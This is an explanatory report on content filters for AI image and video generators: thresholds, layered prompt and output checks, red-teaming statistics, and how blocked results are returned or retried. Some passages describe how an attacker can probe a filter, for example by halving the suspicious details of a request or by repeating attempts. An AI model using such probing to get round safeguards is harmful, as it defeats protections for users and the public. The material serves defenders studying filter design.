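The network learns to predict the velocity v = x − ε, which is the direction from the noise to the picture. At any step, the filter can take the current mixture z and follow the predicted velocity for the remaining time:

estimated x = z + (1 − t)·v

For example, a single number in the picture might have a final value of 0.8 and starting noise of −0.4. A quarter of the way through, the mixture is 0.25 × 0.8 + 0.75 × (−0.4) = −0.1. The true velocity is 1.2, and −0.1 + 0.75 × 1.2 gives exactly 0.8. In practice the network's prediction is off. If it predicts 1.0, the estimate of the final value is 0.65. With the same error three-quarters of the way through, the estimate would be 0.75, because less of the path remains. Checking later is therefore more accurate but saves less time.

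These calculations use the compressed form in which the generator works. EDGE-Shield decodes the estimate into an ordinary picture, turns that into an embedding, and computes its cosine similarity with the embedding of every reference image. If the highest similarity exceeds a threshold, generation stops. The Stable Diffusion filter works similarly, but compares the picture with forbidden phrases instead of reference images. EDGE-Shield calculates the reference embeddings once and stores them, so comparing a picture with 140 references takes little longer than comparing it with ten.

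Taniguchi and colleagues tested EDGE-Shield on two generators, Z-Image-Turbo, which takes 9 steps, and Qwen-Image, which takes 50. The larger of their two datasets has 200 faces and 81 characters or other protected designs. For each one, they used a prompt that should produce it and an unrelated prompt. EDGE-Shield produced a result about 79% sooner on Z-Image-Turbo and about 50% sooner on Qwen-Image than methods that wait for the finished image.

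Its accuracy, measured as ROC-AUC, was about 0.85 on both, comparable to the slower methods. A randomly chosen violating picture therefore had a higher similarity than a randomly chosen unrelated one about 85% of the time. Random guessing would score 0.5 and a perfect filter 1. That is only moderately good for a service, and the test was fairly easy because the non-violating pictures came from unrelated prompts. Real users also ask for people who resemble an actor, or for an original superhero in a red cape.

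Stopping generation early also saves little time when few pictures break the policy. If a service blocks 1 picture in 100, stopping those early saves less than 1% of its total generating time, and all 100 pictures need the extra decoding and comparison. A user with a permitted request still waits for the whole picture. The method makes more sense where violations are common or each generation takes a lot of computation. A picture can also change after the check, so a cautious service would check the finished image too.

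The service can change the rules very easily by adding or deleting a reference picture. But the method covers only what is in the collection. Nudity and gore come in too many forms for a few reference pictures to represent, and earlier checks of unfinished images have used trained classifiers for them. Those classifiers also work only on the categories they were trained on.

### Speed, cost, coverage and updating

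The entries for speed and cost compare the methods with one another, since actual times depend on the model's size and the hardware.

| Method | Speed | Running cost | Coverage | Changing the rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trained classifier or detector | Fast | Low | The categories in its training labels | Adjust thresholds or combine classes; otherwise label images and retrain |
| Hash matching | Very fast | Very low | Copies of listed images, so almost nothing newly generated | Add or delete a hash |
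| CSAM classifier | Fast | Low for computing, high for human review | New abuse images, with uneven recall between groups of children | Retrain on data that few organisations may hold |
| Policy-reading model | Slow if it reasons at length | High | Whatever the policy describes and the model can recognise | Edit the text and test it again |
| Reference check during generation | Verdict before the picture is finished | An extra decoding and comparison for each picture | People, characters and styles in the reference collection | Add or delete a reference picture |

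## Thresholds, layers and the cost of each error

A classifier gives each image a score, and the service blocks images that score above a chosen threshold. Wherever it sets the threshold, it will usually miss some prohibited images and block some permitted ones. Adding another check, such as a prompt filter, reduces the misses but tends to add false blocks.

### Moving the threshold

The table uses the earlier example of 100 generated images, 10 of them prohibited. It repeats the results at a threshold of 0.5 and adds invented results at three other thresholds.

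| Threshold | Prohibited images missed | Permitted images blocked |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 7 | 0 |
| 0.7 | 4 | 3 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 9 |
| 0.3 | 1 | 22 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches two more prohibited images and blocks six more permitted ones, or three false blocks per catch. Lowering it from 0.5 to 0.3 catches only one more prohibited image and blocks 13 more permitted ones. A service that considers a miss five times as bad as a false block should stop at 0.5, while one that considers it 20 times as bad should go down to 0.3. The number of false blocks per catch usually rises as the threshold falls, because most obvious violations score high and most low-scoring images are harmless.

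The number of harmless images a service should be willing to block to stop one harmful image depends on the category. A slightly too bloody cartoon fight does little damage if it gets through, so a service has no reason to block 13 harmless images to stop one. Blocking 13 to stop a sexual image of a child would be easily justified. A single threshold for every category would therefore be too strict for some and too loose for others. Changing a threshold reduces one type of error only by increasing the other, so reducing both requires a classifier that better separates harmful images from harmless ones.

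### Settings for categories, customers and ages

Google lets developers building on its Gemini models set filter thresholds by category. Google's *Understand and configure safety settings* lists four adjustable categories (harassment, hate speech, sexually explicit content and dangerous content) and includes the company's Nano Banana image generators among the supported models. The filter rates content in each category as negligible, low, medium or high, and the developer chooses the lowest level to block. Developers can also turn a filter off, or receive its ratings without blocking and apply their own rules. They cannot change the filters for CSAM or sensitive personal data such as bank account numbers.

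According to Google's *Safety settings*, the adjustable filters are off by default for Gemini 2.5 and later models, because Google considers the models safe enough without them for most uses. A developer who keeps the default settings therefore relies on the model's training and the fixed protections.

The ratings in this version of the service measure how likely content is to be unsafe, not how severe it would be. Google illustrates the difference with two sentences, "The robot punched me" and "The robot slashed me up". The first might get the higher probability even though the second describes a worse injury. For text models on its cloud platform, Google's *Safety and content filters* describes a method that also scores severity and blocks a response if either score reaches the chosen level. One sample response has a hate-speech probability of 0.11, rated negligible, and a severity of 0.28,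 rated low. At the strictest setting, a filter using only probability would release this response, but one that also used severity would block it, even though it is probably not hate speech.

Google's older Imagen models used one three-level filter setting for all categories. *Configure Responsible AI safety settings* warns that the loosest level blocks fewer requests but may let through more objectionable content. A separate setting controlled whether images could show people of all ages, only adults, or no people. Google scheduled Imagen's shutdown for as early as August 2026, and *Migrate from Imagen to a Gemini Image model ("Nano Banana")* lists the setting for people as unsupported in the replacement models. An app that used this setting to keep children out of its images now needs another way to do so.

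Black Forest Labs also uses one scale for everything. Its *Why is my prompt getting moderated?* describes a "safety tolerance" from 0, the strictest, to 5, with a default of 2, and suggests raising it when the filter blocks content that suits the customer's purpose. According to Cloudflare's page on the FLUX.2 [max] model, the number governs the checks on both the request and the output. The maker of a horror game therefore cannot allow more gore without also loosening the check on nudity. OpenAI gives developers two settings for its GPT image models, "auto" and the less restrictive "low". The companies describe these settings in words, not error rates, so a customer has to test what moving from 2 to 3 would do.

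Some thresholds depend on the user. OpenAI's *Sora 2 System Card* (2025) describes stricter thresholds at the video generator's launch for anyone the company believed might be under 18. OpenAI applied even tighter thresholds to videos based on uploads that appeared to show a minor, a more refined version of the Stable Diffusion filter's "special care" rule. It also aimed to keep Sora's public feed suitable for teenagers, whatever the viewer's age, which makes sense because a video in a feed can reach many people who never asked for it.

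Age-based thresholds are only as reliable as the age estimate. An adult mistaken for a 16-year-old gets more false blocks, and a 16-year-old mistaken for an adult loses the extra protection.

### When most blocked outputs are harmless

OpenAI tested Sora 2's safeguards with thousands of adversarial prompts gathered through red-teaming, in which testers try to make a system misbehave. It ran the prompts through a "helpful-only" version of the video model, which lacked the usual training to refuse, and measured how the safeguards handled the results. The safeguards scan frames, captions and audio transcripts. The first two columns of figures in the table are OpenAI's, and the last is calculated from them, assuming that 1 output in 100 is prohibited.

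| Category | Prohibited content blocked | Permitted content released | Share of blocks that would be mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult nudity or sexual content, no real person's likeness | 96.04% | 96.20% | 80% |
| Adult nudity or sexual content, with a likeness | 98.40% | 97.60% | 71% |
| Self-harm | 99.70% | 94.60% | 84% |
| Violence and gore | 95.10% | 97.00% | 76% |
| Political persuasion that breaks policy | 95.52% | 98.67% | 58% |
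| Extremism and hate | 96.82% | 99.11% | 48% |

For nudity without a likeness, most of the videos the filter blocks are permitted, even though it is right about 96% of the time on both prohibited and permitted videos. This happens because prohibited videos are rare. Suppose the service makes 10,000 videos, of which 100 are prohibited. The filter blocks 96 of the prohibited videos and 3.8% of the 9,900 permitted ones, which is 376. About four in five of the 472 blocked videos are therefore permitted.

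The general formula uses p for the share of outputs that are prohibited, r for recall and f for the false-block rate:

precision = r·p / (r·p + f·(1 − p))

With the same two error rates, about 26% of blocks would be mistakes if 1 output in 10 were prohibited, and about 98% if 1 in 1,000 were. Half of all blocks would be correct if about 3.8% of outputs were prohibited. The filter still reduces the number of prohibited videos that users see, from 100 to 4 in the example with 10,000 videos.

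The exact share of blocks that are mistakes is unknown. The prevalence of 1 in 100 is an assumption, and the real rate will differ between categories. The error rates may not carry over to normal use, because they come from prompts chosen to test the safeguards. Permitted videos in such a test are probably closer to breaking the rules than a typical video of a dog on a beach. If the false-block rate on ordinary requests were a tenth as high, at 0.38%, about 28% of blocks would be mistakes instead of 80%.

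False blocks can also be numerous. According to OpenAI's *Introducing Images 2.6* (2026), people create 4 billion images a week with the company's products. At that volume, a false-block rate of 0.1% would mean about 4 million permitted images blocked every week.

OpenAI may also use a stricter threshold for self-harm, which has both the highest recall and the highest false-block rate in the Sora 2 figures. A different threshold cannot explain the gap between the two nudity rows, because the filter does better on both measures when a real person's likeness is involved. The classifier may be better at those cases, the test cases may have been easier, or the additional safeguards OpenAI applied to videos of real people may have helped.

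A good prompt filter lowers the output filter's precision. It removes many of the worst requests before generation, so the output filter catches fewer violations but still blocks nearly as many harmless images by mistake. If the output filter's precision falls, a service should check whether its prompt filter has improved before concluding that the classifier has got worse.

### Two checks on the same images

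OpenAI's adversarial test of Images 2.0 provides the most detailed public figures on how the two kinds of filter work together. The model's *System Card* (April 2026) gives results for its ordinary and thinking modes.

| | Ordinary mode | Thinking mode |
|---|---|---|
| Images generated | 3,112 | 6,944 |
| Prohibited images | 685 (22.0%) | 464 (6.7%) |
| Caught by the output check | 598 (87.3%) | 357 (76.9%) |
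| Caught by the prompt check | 529 (77.2%) | 222 (47.8%) |
| Caught by at least one check | 658 (96.1%) | 406 (87.5%) |
| Missed by both | 27 (3.9%) | 58 (12.5%) |
| Safe results | 3,085 (99.1%) | 6,886 (99.2%) |

In ordinary mode, the output check missed 87 of the 685 prohibited images and the prompt check missed 156. How many both missed depends on whether they failed on the same ones. If the prompt check had caught only images that the output check also caught, adding it would have achieved nothing and 87 would still have got through. If the two checks made their errors independently, the expected number missed by both would be

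685 × (87 / 685) × (156 / 685) ≈ 20

The actual number was 27. The prompt check missed 31% of the images that the output check missed, but only 22% of those that the output check caught. An image that gets past one check is therefore somewhat more likely to get past the other. One likely reason is that OpenAI uses its safety reasoning model on both inputs and outputs, so a symbol the model fails to recognize, or a rule it applies too narrowly, can cause an error in both checks.

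The overlap is small, though. Seven extra images could be partly due to chance, and in thinking mode 58 images were left, compared with about 56 if the errors had been independent. In ordinary mode, adding the prompt check cut the misses from 87 to 27, most of the improvement that a fully independent check would have given. This is good evidence for checking both the request and the result, which give the filter different information about the same image. It is weaker evidence for adding a second output classifier, since one trained on the same labels would probably fail on many of the same pictures.

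OpenAI measured the two checks separately on the same finished images. In actual use, the prompt check would have prevented 529 of them. The output check would have received the other 156 and caught 129, or 83%, a little below its 87% on the full set. Images whose prompts looked acceptable seem to be slightly harder to catch.

One layer can catch what another misses only if both check for the same things. In Google's published list of filter categories for image generation on its cloud service, hate, violence and sexual content have codes for both prompts and images. "Dangerous content", vulgar language and personal information have codes only for prompts, while a code for people and faces applies only to images. If a user words a dangerous request innocently, the image filter can catch the result only under another category, such as violence or prohibited content.

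Each layer also adds its own false blocks. If two checks each block 2% of permitted requests, together they block between 2% and 4%, depending on how much their mistakes overlap. The April results do not include these false blocks. In ordinary mode, the grader found nothing wrong with 2,427 of the 3,112 images. OpenAI counts all of them as safe results and does not report how many its checks would have blocked, so a filter that blocked every image would score 100% on this measure.

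### Lower recall with a similar result

Judged by recall alone, thinking mode looks worse. The checks caught 87.5% of its prohibited images, against 96.1% in ordinary mode, and so missed about three times as large a share. Yet almost the same share of results was safe, because thinking mode produced far fewer prohibited images in the first place:

- Ordinary mode: 22.0% prohibited × 3.9% missed ≈ 0.9% unsafe and released
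- Thinking mode: 6.7% prohibited × 12.5% missed ≈ 0.8% unsafe and released

OpenAI attributes this drop to training the model to turn bad requests into safe pictures, and that training probably explains the lower recall too. If the model handles most of the blatant requests itself, the remaining violations will tend to be subtle. The prompt check's recall fell the most, from 77.2% to 47.8%, as one would expect if those violations came mainly from prompts that looked innocent.

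Recall therefore cannot rank two services, or two modes of one service, unless their filters check similar images. Improving the generator can lower the filter's recall without making users less safe. The difference between 99.1% and 99.2% is also too small to show that thinking mode is safer. OpenAI ran the thinking-mode prompts more than once because the first run produced too few violations to measure recall well, but repeating a prompt gives less information than using a new one.

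### Images 2.5 by category

In September 2026, OpenAI published results on adversarial prompts for two versions of Images 2.5, Sunburst and Flare, with Images 2.0 as a baseline. The first two columns show how often Sunburst produced a safe picture and how often OpenAI's safeguards blocked an unsafe one. The other three show how often an unsafe picture would have reached the user.

| Category | Safe picture (Sunburst) | Unsafe, blocked (Sunburst) | Unsafe, shown (Sunburst) | Unsafe, shown (Flare) | Unsafe, shown (Images 2.0) |
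|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual | 10.4% | 89.1% | 0.52% | 1.04% | 2.07% |
| Hate | 87.7% | 11.9% | 0.36% | 0.36% | 0.36% |
| Violence and gore | 83.1% | 16.3% | 0.64% | 1.93% | 1.93% |
| Extremism | 84.6% | 15.4% | 0.00% | 0.00% | 2.56% |
| Self-harm | 76.6% | 22.3% | 1.13% | 1.13% | 1.51% |
| Political | 90.4% | 9.2% | 0.35% | 0.71% | 1.06% |
| Abuse | 72.9% | 25.4% | 1.69% | 2.54% | 2.54% |
| Violent and nonviolent wrongdoing | 86.9% | 10.2% | 2.86% | 3.27% | 2.45% |
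| Other, such as religious figures | 74.5% | 23.9% | 1.64% | 1.53% | 2.08% |
| All prompts | 77.0% | 21.9% | 1.09% | 1.41% | 1.64% |

Sexual prompts led to an unsafe attempt about 90% of the time, but the safeguards stopped more than 99% of those attempts. Prompts about wrongdoing led to an unsafe attempt about 13% of the time, and the safeguards stopped only 78% of those. As a result, Sunburst would have shown an unsafe image more than five times as often for wrongdoing as for sexual content. Part of the gap could be explained by how visible the harm is, since nudity can usually be seen in the picture, whereas an image that helps someone commit fraud may look like an ordinary document.

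The table is only weak evidence that Images 2.5 lets through fewer unsafe images than Images 2.0. OpenAI found no statistically significant difference, either overall or in any category. For example, the percentages for extremism are consistent with a set of only 39 prompts. If so, the fall from 2.56% to zero represents one image, and even with no failures in 39 attempts, the true rate could plausibly be as high as about 7%.

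The differences that did pass OpenAI's significance test were in the pictures generated, before any were blocked. Both new versions produced safe pictures more often than Images 2.0, overall and in the hate category, which left fewer unsafe ones to block. OpenAI did not adjust for the large number of comparisons, so one or two of the category results could be due to chance. OpenAI released Images 2.6 in November and lists a separate system card for it on its *Deployment safety* page, so these results describe the previous model.

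### What a developer's own test can show

A fixed set of adversarial prompts helps compare versions of a system. When OpenAI gives the same prompts to Images 2.0 and 2.5, a difference in their results cannot come from one model getting easier requests. The developer can also see which categories are weak and, as outsiders rarely can, which layer failed.

The results don't measure how often users see prohibited images. Almost nobody writes prompts like the ones in the test, so the true number should be far lower than the 44 million a week you would get by multiplying Sunburst's 1.09% by OpenAI's 4 billion weekly images. Estimating the true number would take a carefully labeled random sample of real outputs.

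A test score also depends on the test. OpenAI's April results for Images 2.0 imply that about 0.9% of adversarial attempts would have shown an unsafe picture. In September, when OpenAI used the same model as the baseline for Images 2.5, the figure was 1.64%. OpenAI had presumably changed the prompts, the grader or the safeguards in between. Since the figure nearly doubled under the same model name, comparing scores from different companies' tests tells a reader very little.

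Errors by the grader can also hide the filters' mistakes. Taking the consensus of ten judgements per image reduces random errors but not consistent ones. If the grader and the safety reasoning model both fail to recognise a hateful symbol, the test counts the picture as safe. If the grader was wrong about 1% of the 2,427 images it considered acceptable in April, and the filters passed those images too, the true number of missed images was about 51 rather than 27, and combined recall was about 93% rather than 96.1%.

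OpenAI used what it learned from red-teaming to adjust Sora 2's prompt filters, blocklists and thresholds, and it also gathered its test prompts through red-teaming. OpenAI does not say in the system card whether it kept the test prompts separate from those it used for tuning. If it did not, the filters will look better in the test than they would against new prompts.

Real attackers also learn from failure, which a test with a fixed list of prompts doesn't capture, and they can try as often as the service allows. If each attempt had an independent 0.9% chance of success, someone who tried 100 times would have about a 60% chance of getting at least one unsafe image. One person's attempts are not independent, and a service can suspend the account, but a 99% success rate per prompt still offers much less protection against a persistent user than it seems to.

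Developers sometimes publish a conclusion without the figures. OpenAI asked a bioweapons expert to examine pictures from Images 2.0, such as infographics about dangerous substances, and the expert judged a few accurate enough to help a novice. The company wrote a biological-risk policy for images and tested its safety reasoning model on 772 images. It reported only that recall and precision were comparable to those of its safeguards for text. Withholding exact figures is reasonable because they might help an attacker, but outsiders then can't judge whether the filter is good enough. In OpenAI's later tests, Images 2.5 did not reach the company's "High" level of biological capability. OpenAI kept the stricter policy anyway, accepting some extra false blocks because a miss could do so much harm.

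## What the user receives in place of a blocked image

When a filter blocks an image, many services send the user a replacement output, such as a black picture. Others return an empty result with a code, or an edited version of the blocked image. The choice affects whether an honest user can find out what went wrong, and how much someone trying to evade the filter can learn.

### Replacements, refusals, errors and edits

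A replacement output appears where the picture would have been, so a person or program may mistake it for the real result. A text refusal usually means that the model declined to make a picture. An error means that the request failed, possibly for reasons unrelated to safety. An edited image keeps most of what the model generated.

Google lets developers distinguish some of these cases. When one of its Gemini image models declines a request, it usually replies in text with the finish reason "STOP", which is also the value for an ordinary answer. When the filter blocks a finished picture, the finish reason is "IMAGE_SAFETY" or a similar value. A program that checks only for "STOP" would treat a refusal as a success.

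### Black, grey and stock pictures

When Stable Diffusion's filter finds a picture too similar to a forbidden phrase, it replaces the picture with a black one of the same size. The code that Hugging Face hosts also returns a list of which pictures it flagged and writes a warning to the program's log. If an app ignores both, the user sees a black rectangle with no explanation.

A black picture can also come from a technical fault. In the forum thread *Very strict NSFW censor*, Kelmeilia got one after asking for an astronaut riding a horse on Mars. Kelmeilia suspected that a graphics card problem had produced a plain green image, which the filter then flagged. In another thread, *Creation of Images from Text-Prompt (Customized Training)*, a user still got a black picture after switching the filter off, along with a warning about invalid numbers. The blog post that Boykis quotes about black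 pictures describes the filter only as a possible cause.

The original Stable Diffusion script used a stock picture instead. According to a copy on Hugging Face, the script loads a file called "rick.jpeg", resizes it to match the blocked picture and saves it with the other results. The name suggests the singer Rick Astley, the subject of an internet prank. If the file fails to load, the black picture stays.

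A person would probably recognize the stock picture as a joke, but a program collecting the files might not detect the replacement. The script adds the same invisible watermark to the stock picture as to the generated ones, and prints the same closing message whether or not it has replaced anything. The only notice of a replacement is the filter's warning in the log.

Ideogram 4, a newer open-weight model, returns a flat grey image. mflux-community, which distributes a version of the model for Apple computers, warns that users can easily mistake this image for something other than a block. The model was trained only on captions in JSON, a structured format, and it often blocks harmless requests written as ordinary sentences. The grey image doesn't show users that the format was the problem. According to ComfyUI, an app for running image models, the filter is part of the model's weights, so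 the app cannot adjust it or switch it off.

### Blurred pictures, empty results and codes

On its hosted service, Stability AI blurs flagged images or prevents them from being generated. A blurred image only partly replaces the original, because it keeps some of the colours and shapes. The user can see that the model made something and may be able to guess which part caused the problem. A service should not send even a blurred copy of CSAM.

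An empty result is harder to misread. OctoAI's *Trust & Safety API responses* describes a reply in which the image field is "null" and a field called "removed_for_safety" is set to true. This confirms that the filter removed the picture, but the developer has to write the explanation that the user sees. When OctoAI's prompt filter blocked a request, the service sent an error with a message about its acceptable use policy.

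The image service Leonardo's *Guide to Handling Not Safe for Work Image Generation (NSFW)* describes returning the flagged picture, marked "nsfw", and letting the developer decide whether to show it. If the app ignores the mark, users see the picture unfiltered. Leonardo is stricter with prompts and blocks some of them. Its sample error message includes the word that caused the block, "nude".

Black Forest Labs returns one of two statuses in place of a blocked image. "Request Moderated" means that the filter flagged the prompt or an uploaded image before generation, and "Content Moderated" means that it flagged the result. Neither status includes the category of harm. The company advises customers to rephrase the prompt or loosen the filter, and anyone who thinks the block was a mistake can send the request's ID to support.

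Google's codes identify the category. In its image generation list, 61493863 means violence in the prompt and 56562880 means violence in the picture. Google included these codes by default with the older Imagen models, but developers could turn them off.

Google Cloud's sample message for the video model Veo states that an uploaded image breaks the usage guidelines, invites feedback and ends with the code 15236754. The user has to look up the code to learn that the filter found the likeness of a prominent person. If the filter blocks only some of the videos in a request, Veo returns fewer than the user asked for.

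### Who pays for a blocked result

Stability AI does not charge for a picture it blurs by mistake, and Black Forest Labs charges only for successful generations. Google's position on Veo has been less clear to its customers. In the forum thread *Veo 3.1 Fast*, a developer asked whether Google charges for blocked videos, which the safety documentation did not explain. According to an error message that another developer quotes in *Veo 3.1 audio-safety false positives are burning a huge share*, the attempt was free. Each attempt still counted towards a limit of ten a day, so three blocks used up 30% of the allowance.

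SpaceXAI takes the opposite approach. According to its *Pricing* page, which covers the Grok models, the company still charges for generation when a request breaks its guidelines. In one of its developer interfaces, it charges $0.05 for violations caught before generation. Its image models cost $0.02 to $0.05 per picture, so a request stopped early can cost more than a finished picture.

Charging for blocked images covers the cost of generating them and might discourage people from testing the filter's limits. But 1,000 blocked images at $0.04 each would cost $40, which is unlikely to deter a determined attacker. Charging also makes honest users pay for the filter's mistakes and gives the company less financial reason to fix them.

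### Replacing only the prohibited part

All these methods discard the whole picture, even if only a small part of it breaks the rules. *REVISION* (Singh, Singh and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that changes only that part. The system works on finished pictures from any generator and needs no training.

ReVision begins by sending the picture and a written policy to a vision-language model, Gemini 3.5 Flash in the main tests. For each prohibited element, the model returns:

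- a label, such as "nudity" or "weapon";
- a description of the element and a description of a safe replacement;
- a few words that tell the editing software what to change;
- the coordinates of a box around the element.

An existing editing program called LOCATEdit then makes the change. It finds the parts of the picture that match the words it received and marks them on a grid called a mask, with 1 for "edit" and 0 for "leave alone". The mask can mistakenly include similar things nearby. In one example, the program was supposed to clothe a naked woman but also altered the clothed man beside her.

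ReVision prevents this by editing only where the mask and the box overlap. In this simplified row of six grid cells, the woman occupies the first three and the man the last two:

| | Cell 1 | Cell 2 | Cell 3 | Cell 4 | Cell 5 | Cell 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mask | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Box | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Area edited | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The box alone would be too crude because it includes background around the woman, and the mask alone would change the man. But if the two people overlapped, the box could include part of him.

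Singh and colleagues tested ReVision on 800 images from two generators. Half showed one prohibited element, and half showed two or three people or objects together. In the more crowded scenes, confining edits to a box reduced unwanted change outside it from 0.166 to 0.058 on LPIPS, a measure of how different two pictures look, where 0 means identical. This restriction made an improvement almost certain, and the score doesn't include damage to harmless things inside the box.

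Finding the prohibited element was harder. Gemini identified the right category in 88.4% of images overall, but the rate ranged from 99.8% for copyrighted characters to 60.4% for smoking and alcohol and 59.3% for nudity. The nudity figure may be too low, because the researchers labelled each image according to its prompt, and many of the men labelled nude were at least partly clothed. NudeNet, the body-part detector, found no nudity in any edited picture, but editing cannot help with a picture that Gemini fails to flag.

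When the researchers used GPT-4o instead, it refused to analyse 41 of the images, 40 of which showed public figures. A service that uses such a model as a filter needs a rule for images the model refuses to analyse, because releasing them would be risky and blocking them would stop some permitted ones.

In a separate test, 35 computer science students looked at 18 original and 18 edited pictures. They recognised the prohibited content in about 96% of their judgements of the originals and 15.4% of those of the edited pictures. The second figure falls to 10.2%, or 64 of 630 judgements, if vague answers such as "superhero" are not counted. Nearly all of those 64 could come from just two pictures in which almost every student recognised the content, so the result is encouraging, but 18 edited pictures are too few to give a reliable failure rate.

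Editing also takes time. Gemini took a median of 7.2 seconds to check each picture, and each edit added one or two seconds. Every user would wait for the check, even if their picture needed no changes. An open model running locally took 1.6 seconds but was less accurate overall.

Partial replacement makes most sense when the prohibited part is separate from the picture's purpose, such as a cartoon mouse in the background of a birthday party. It makes much less sense for a picture of a massacre, where removing everything prohibited would leave little of what the user asked for.

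### One reply for every block, or a stated reason

A service can send the same reply for every blocked image or give the reason for each block. The argument for a uniform reply is that giving reasons helps people who are probing the filter. Singh and colleagues assume such an attacker, who cannot see inside the system but can adjust each request based on the last result.

Giving the same reply to every blocked request slows a systematic attacker but hides little about what triggered the filter. Suppose a blocked request contains eight suspicious details, and only one of them triggers the filter. A reply that names the detail gives the attacker the answer immediately. With a uniform reply, the attacker can remove half of the details, see whether the request passes, and keep halving the group that contains the trigger. This takes three more attempts if the filter behaves consistently. Random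 variation between images would make the search slower, but an attacker with a script can repeat each test.

Honest users need the same information but are less likely to search for it systematically. The developer with the Veo problem was making an animated historical scene set in the 1940s. The error message mentioned an audio problem, which could be due to safety filters "or other processing issues". The developer reworded the description of a crowd, then removed the crowd, and got the same message for all three versions. The developer eventually suspected the composition of the shot rather than the prompt's content, but had no way to check.

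A reply can also admit that the filter makes mistakes but not help users correct them. IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Bing Image Creator Users Receive Content Warning For Harmless Prompts* reports that Bing warned a user who had asked for a cat in a cowboy hat and boots. The service acknowledged that it could block safe content by mistake and pointed users to its content policy, which would not help much when the prompt was already harmless.

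The objection to telling users why an image was blocked is that it shows them what to disguise. Someone who learns that Leonardo blocked the word "nude" can try synonyms until one works. Even Black Forest Labs' two statuses can help an attacker, who might see "Content Moderated", know that the prompt passed the first check and only the picture failed, and submit the same prompt again in the hope of a different picture.

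The details matter more than the choice between giving a reason and giving none. Suppose a user asks for a politician in a bar fight, and the filter blocks the picture because of the politician's face:

| Reply | What an honest user can do | What an attacker learns |
|---|---|---|
| Black picture with no message | Guess whether it was a block or a fault | Very little from one attempt |
| "Content Moderated" | Try again, or contest the block | The prompt passed the first check |
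| Code for a prominent person | Ask for an invented politician | The face caused the block, and the fight may be allowed |
| Exact score and threshold | Make a small change and try again | How close each attempt comes to passing |

For most categories, the third reply seems the best compromise. It lets an honest user fix the request in one step, while an attacker learns only what a few more attempts would probably have revealed. Exact scores, however, would let an attacker improve a disguise gradually, even while every attempt fails.

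A vaguer reply is easier to justify for child safety, where helping an attacker could do far more harm. Google's Veo list puts child safety and "other sensitive content" under the same heading. Users wrongly flagged by the filter still need a way to appeal, but they don't need a detailed reason to do so, because a reviewer can find the case from a request ID.

### A substitute without a notice

A service could also send a neutral picture without telling the user that it replaces the one they requested. Windows Latest (2024) reported that Bing Image Creator did something similar. It swapped words about kindness and belonging into prompts that seemed violent, and sometimes produced pictures of dogs when the prompt had nothing to do with animals. One user complained, "I'd rather it just block the images than mock me like that".

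These reports don't establish that an output filter was responsible. Bing may have rewritten the prompts before generation, or the model may have failed to follow them. The users could not tell which had happened, so they didn't know whether to reword the request, report a fault or contest a block.

A service that sends a substitute image without announcing it extends the argument for uniform replies, because it tries to hide the block itself. An attacker who asked for a knife fight and received a picture of a puppy would probably notice the block. A closer substitute, such as two men shaking hands, might look like an ordinary generation error and slow down an automated attack. But the attacker could use a vision-language model to check whether each image matched the request, so the delay would probably be small.

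An unexplained replacement image is more likely to mislead an honest user. A teacher who asks for a battle scene and gets a peaceful meadow may conclude that the model is bad at history. The teacher doesn't know that an image was blocked and so won't complain about it, and the service may not discover that its filter is too strict. An app that publishes pictures automatically could put the meadow in a lesson about the battle.

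Subtler changes raise the same problem. A user would notice a missing politician, but might not notice that a man in the background was no longer holding a gun. OpenAI's system card for Images 2.0, whose thinking mode turns bad requests into safe pictures, does not mention telling the user about the change. Singh and colleagues do not discuss notifying users of ReVision's changes either.

A notice such as "We changed this picture to meet our content rules" would solve most of this without naming a category or revealing a score. Even a service that prefers uniform replies could put the same notice on every replaced or edited picture.

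## Generating again after a block

A service that blocks an image can try again instead of sending a replacement output. This often helps honest users, because a harmless prompt that produced one bad image will usually produce a good one next time. But each new attempt is another chance for a bad image to get past the filter, and if the service changes the prompt, the new image may be one the user didn't want.

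### Three ways to try again

The service can generate again from the same prompt with a different seed, so any image that passes still answers the original request. Stable Diffusion leaves this to the user. *Potential NSFW content was detected in one or more images*, by pventura1976, quotes its warning, which ends with "Try again with a different prompt and/or seed." Generating again helps only if the cause of the block varies with the seed. It will not fix a graphics card fault that affects every image.

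The service can also rewrite the prompt, usually with a language model that removes whatever seems likely to cause a violation. This changes what the picture shows. For example, "a boxer covered in blood" might become "a tired boxer after a match".

The service can also keep the prompt and add an instruction about style or composition, such as "as a watercolour" or "seen from a distance". The subject should stay the same, but a painted wound is less likely than a photographic one to exceed a threshold for gore.

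### The risk of retrying until something passes

Suppose a service keeps making new draws until one passes the filter. Let p be the chance that a draw is prohibited, r the filter's recall and f its false-block rate. Each attempt can end in three ways:

- The service shows a prohibited image, with probability p(1 − r).
- The service shows a permitted image, with probability (1 − p)(1 − f).
- The filter blocks the image, rightly or wrongly, and the service tries again.

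Blocks only delay the outcome, so the chance that the image finally shown is prohibited depends on the two ways of showing one:

p(1 − r) / [p(1 − r) + (1 − p)(1 − f)]

Suppose a filter blocks 90% of prohibited images (r = 0.9) and 5% of permitted ones (f = 0.05), and the service retries until an image passes. If 20% of generated images are prohibited (p = 0.2), the chance that the image shown is prohibited is 0.02 / (0.02 + 0.76), or about 2.6%. With a single attempt, the chance of showing a prohibited image is 2%, so retrying adds little risk. If p is 0.9, the chance with retries is 0.09 / (0.09 + 0.095), or about 49%, compared with 9% for a single attempt. If every generated image is prohibited, a service that retries without limit will eventually show one.

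The table gives the results for the same filter with different limits on the number of attempts.

| Attempts allowed | Prohibited image shown (p = 0.2) | Nothing shown (p = 0.2) | Prohibited image shown (p = 0.9) | Nothing shown (p = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.0% | 22.0% | 9.0% | 81.5% |
| 2 | 2.4% | 4.8% | 16.3% | 66.4% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 1.1% | 22.3% | 54.1% |
| No limit | 2.6% | 0% | 48.6% | 0% |

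The filter is equally accurate on every attempt. When p is 0.9, about 49% of the images that pass are prohibited, whichever attempt they pass on. With a single attempt, most users see nothing. Retrying gives more of them an image, so more of them see a prohibited one. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) uses the same formula, without false blocks, for wrong answers to maths problems that get past a checker.

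Some prompts have a high p. Schramowski gives three that led Stable Diffusion to produce inappropriate images 20%, 60% and 80% of the time. One of them described only veins on an arm forming a rose.

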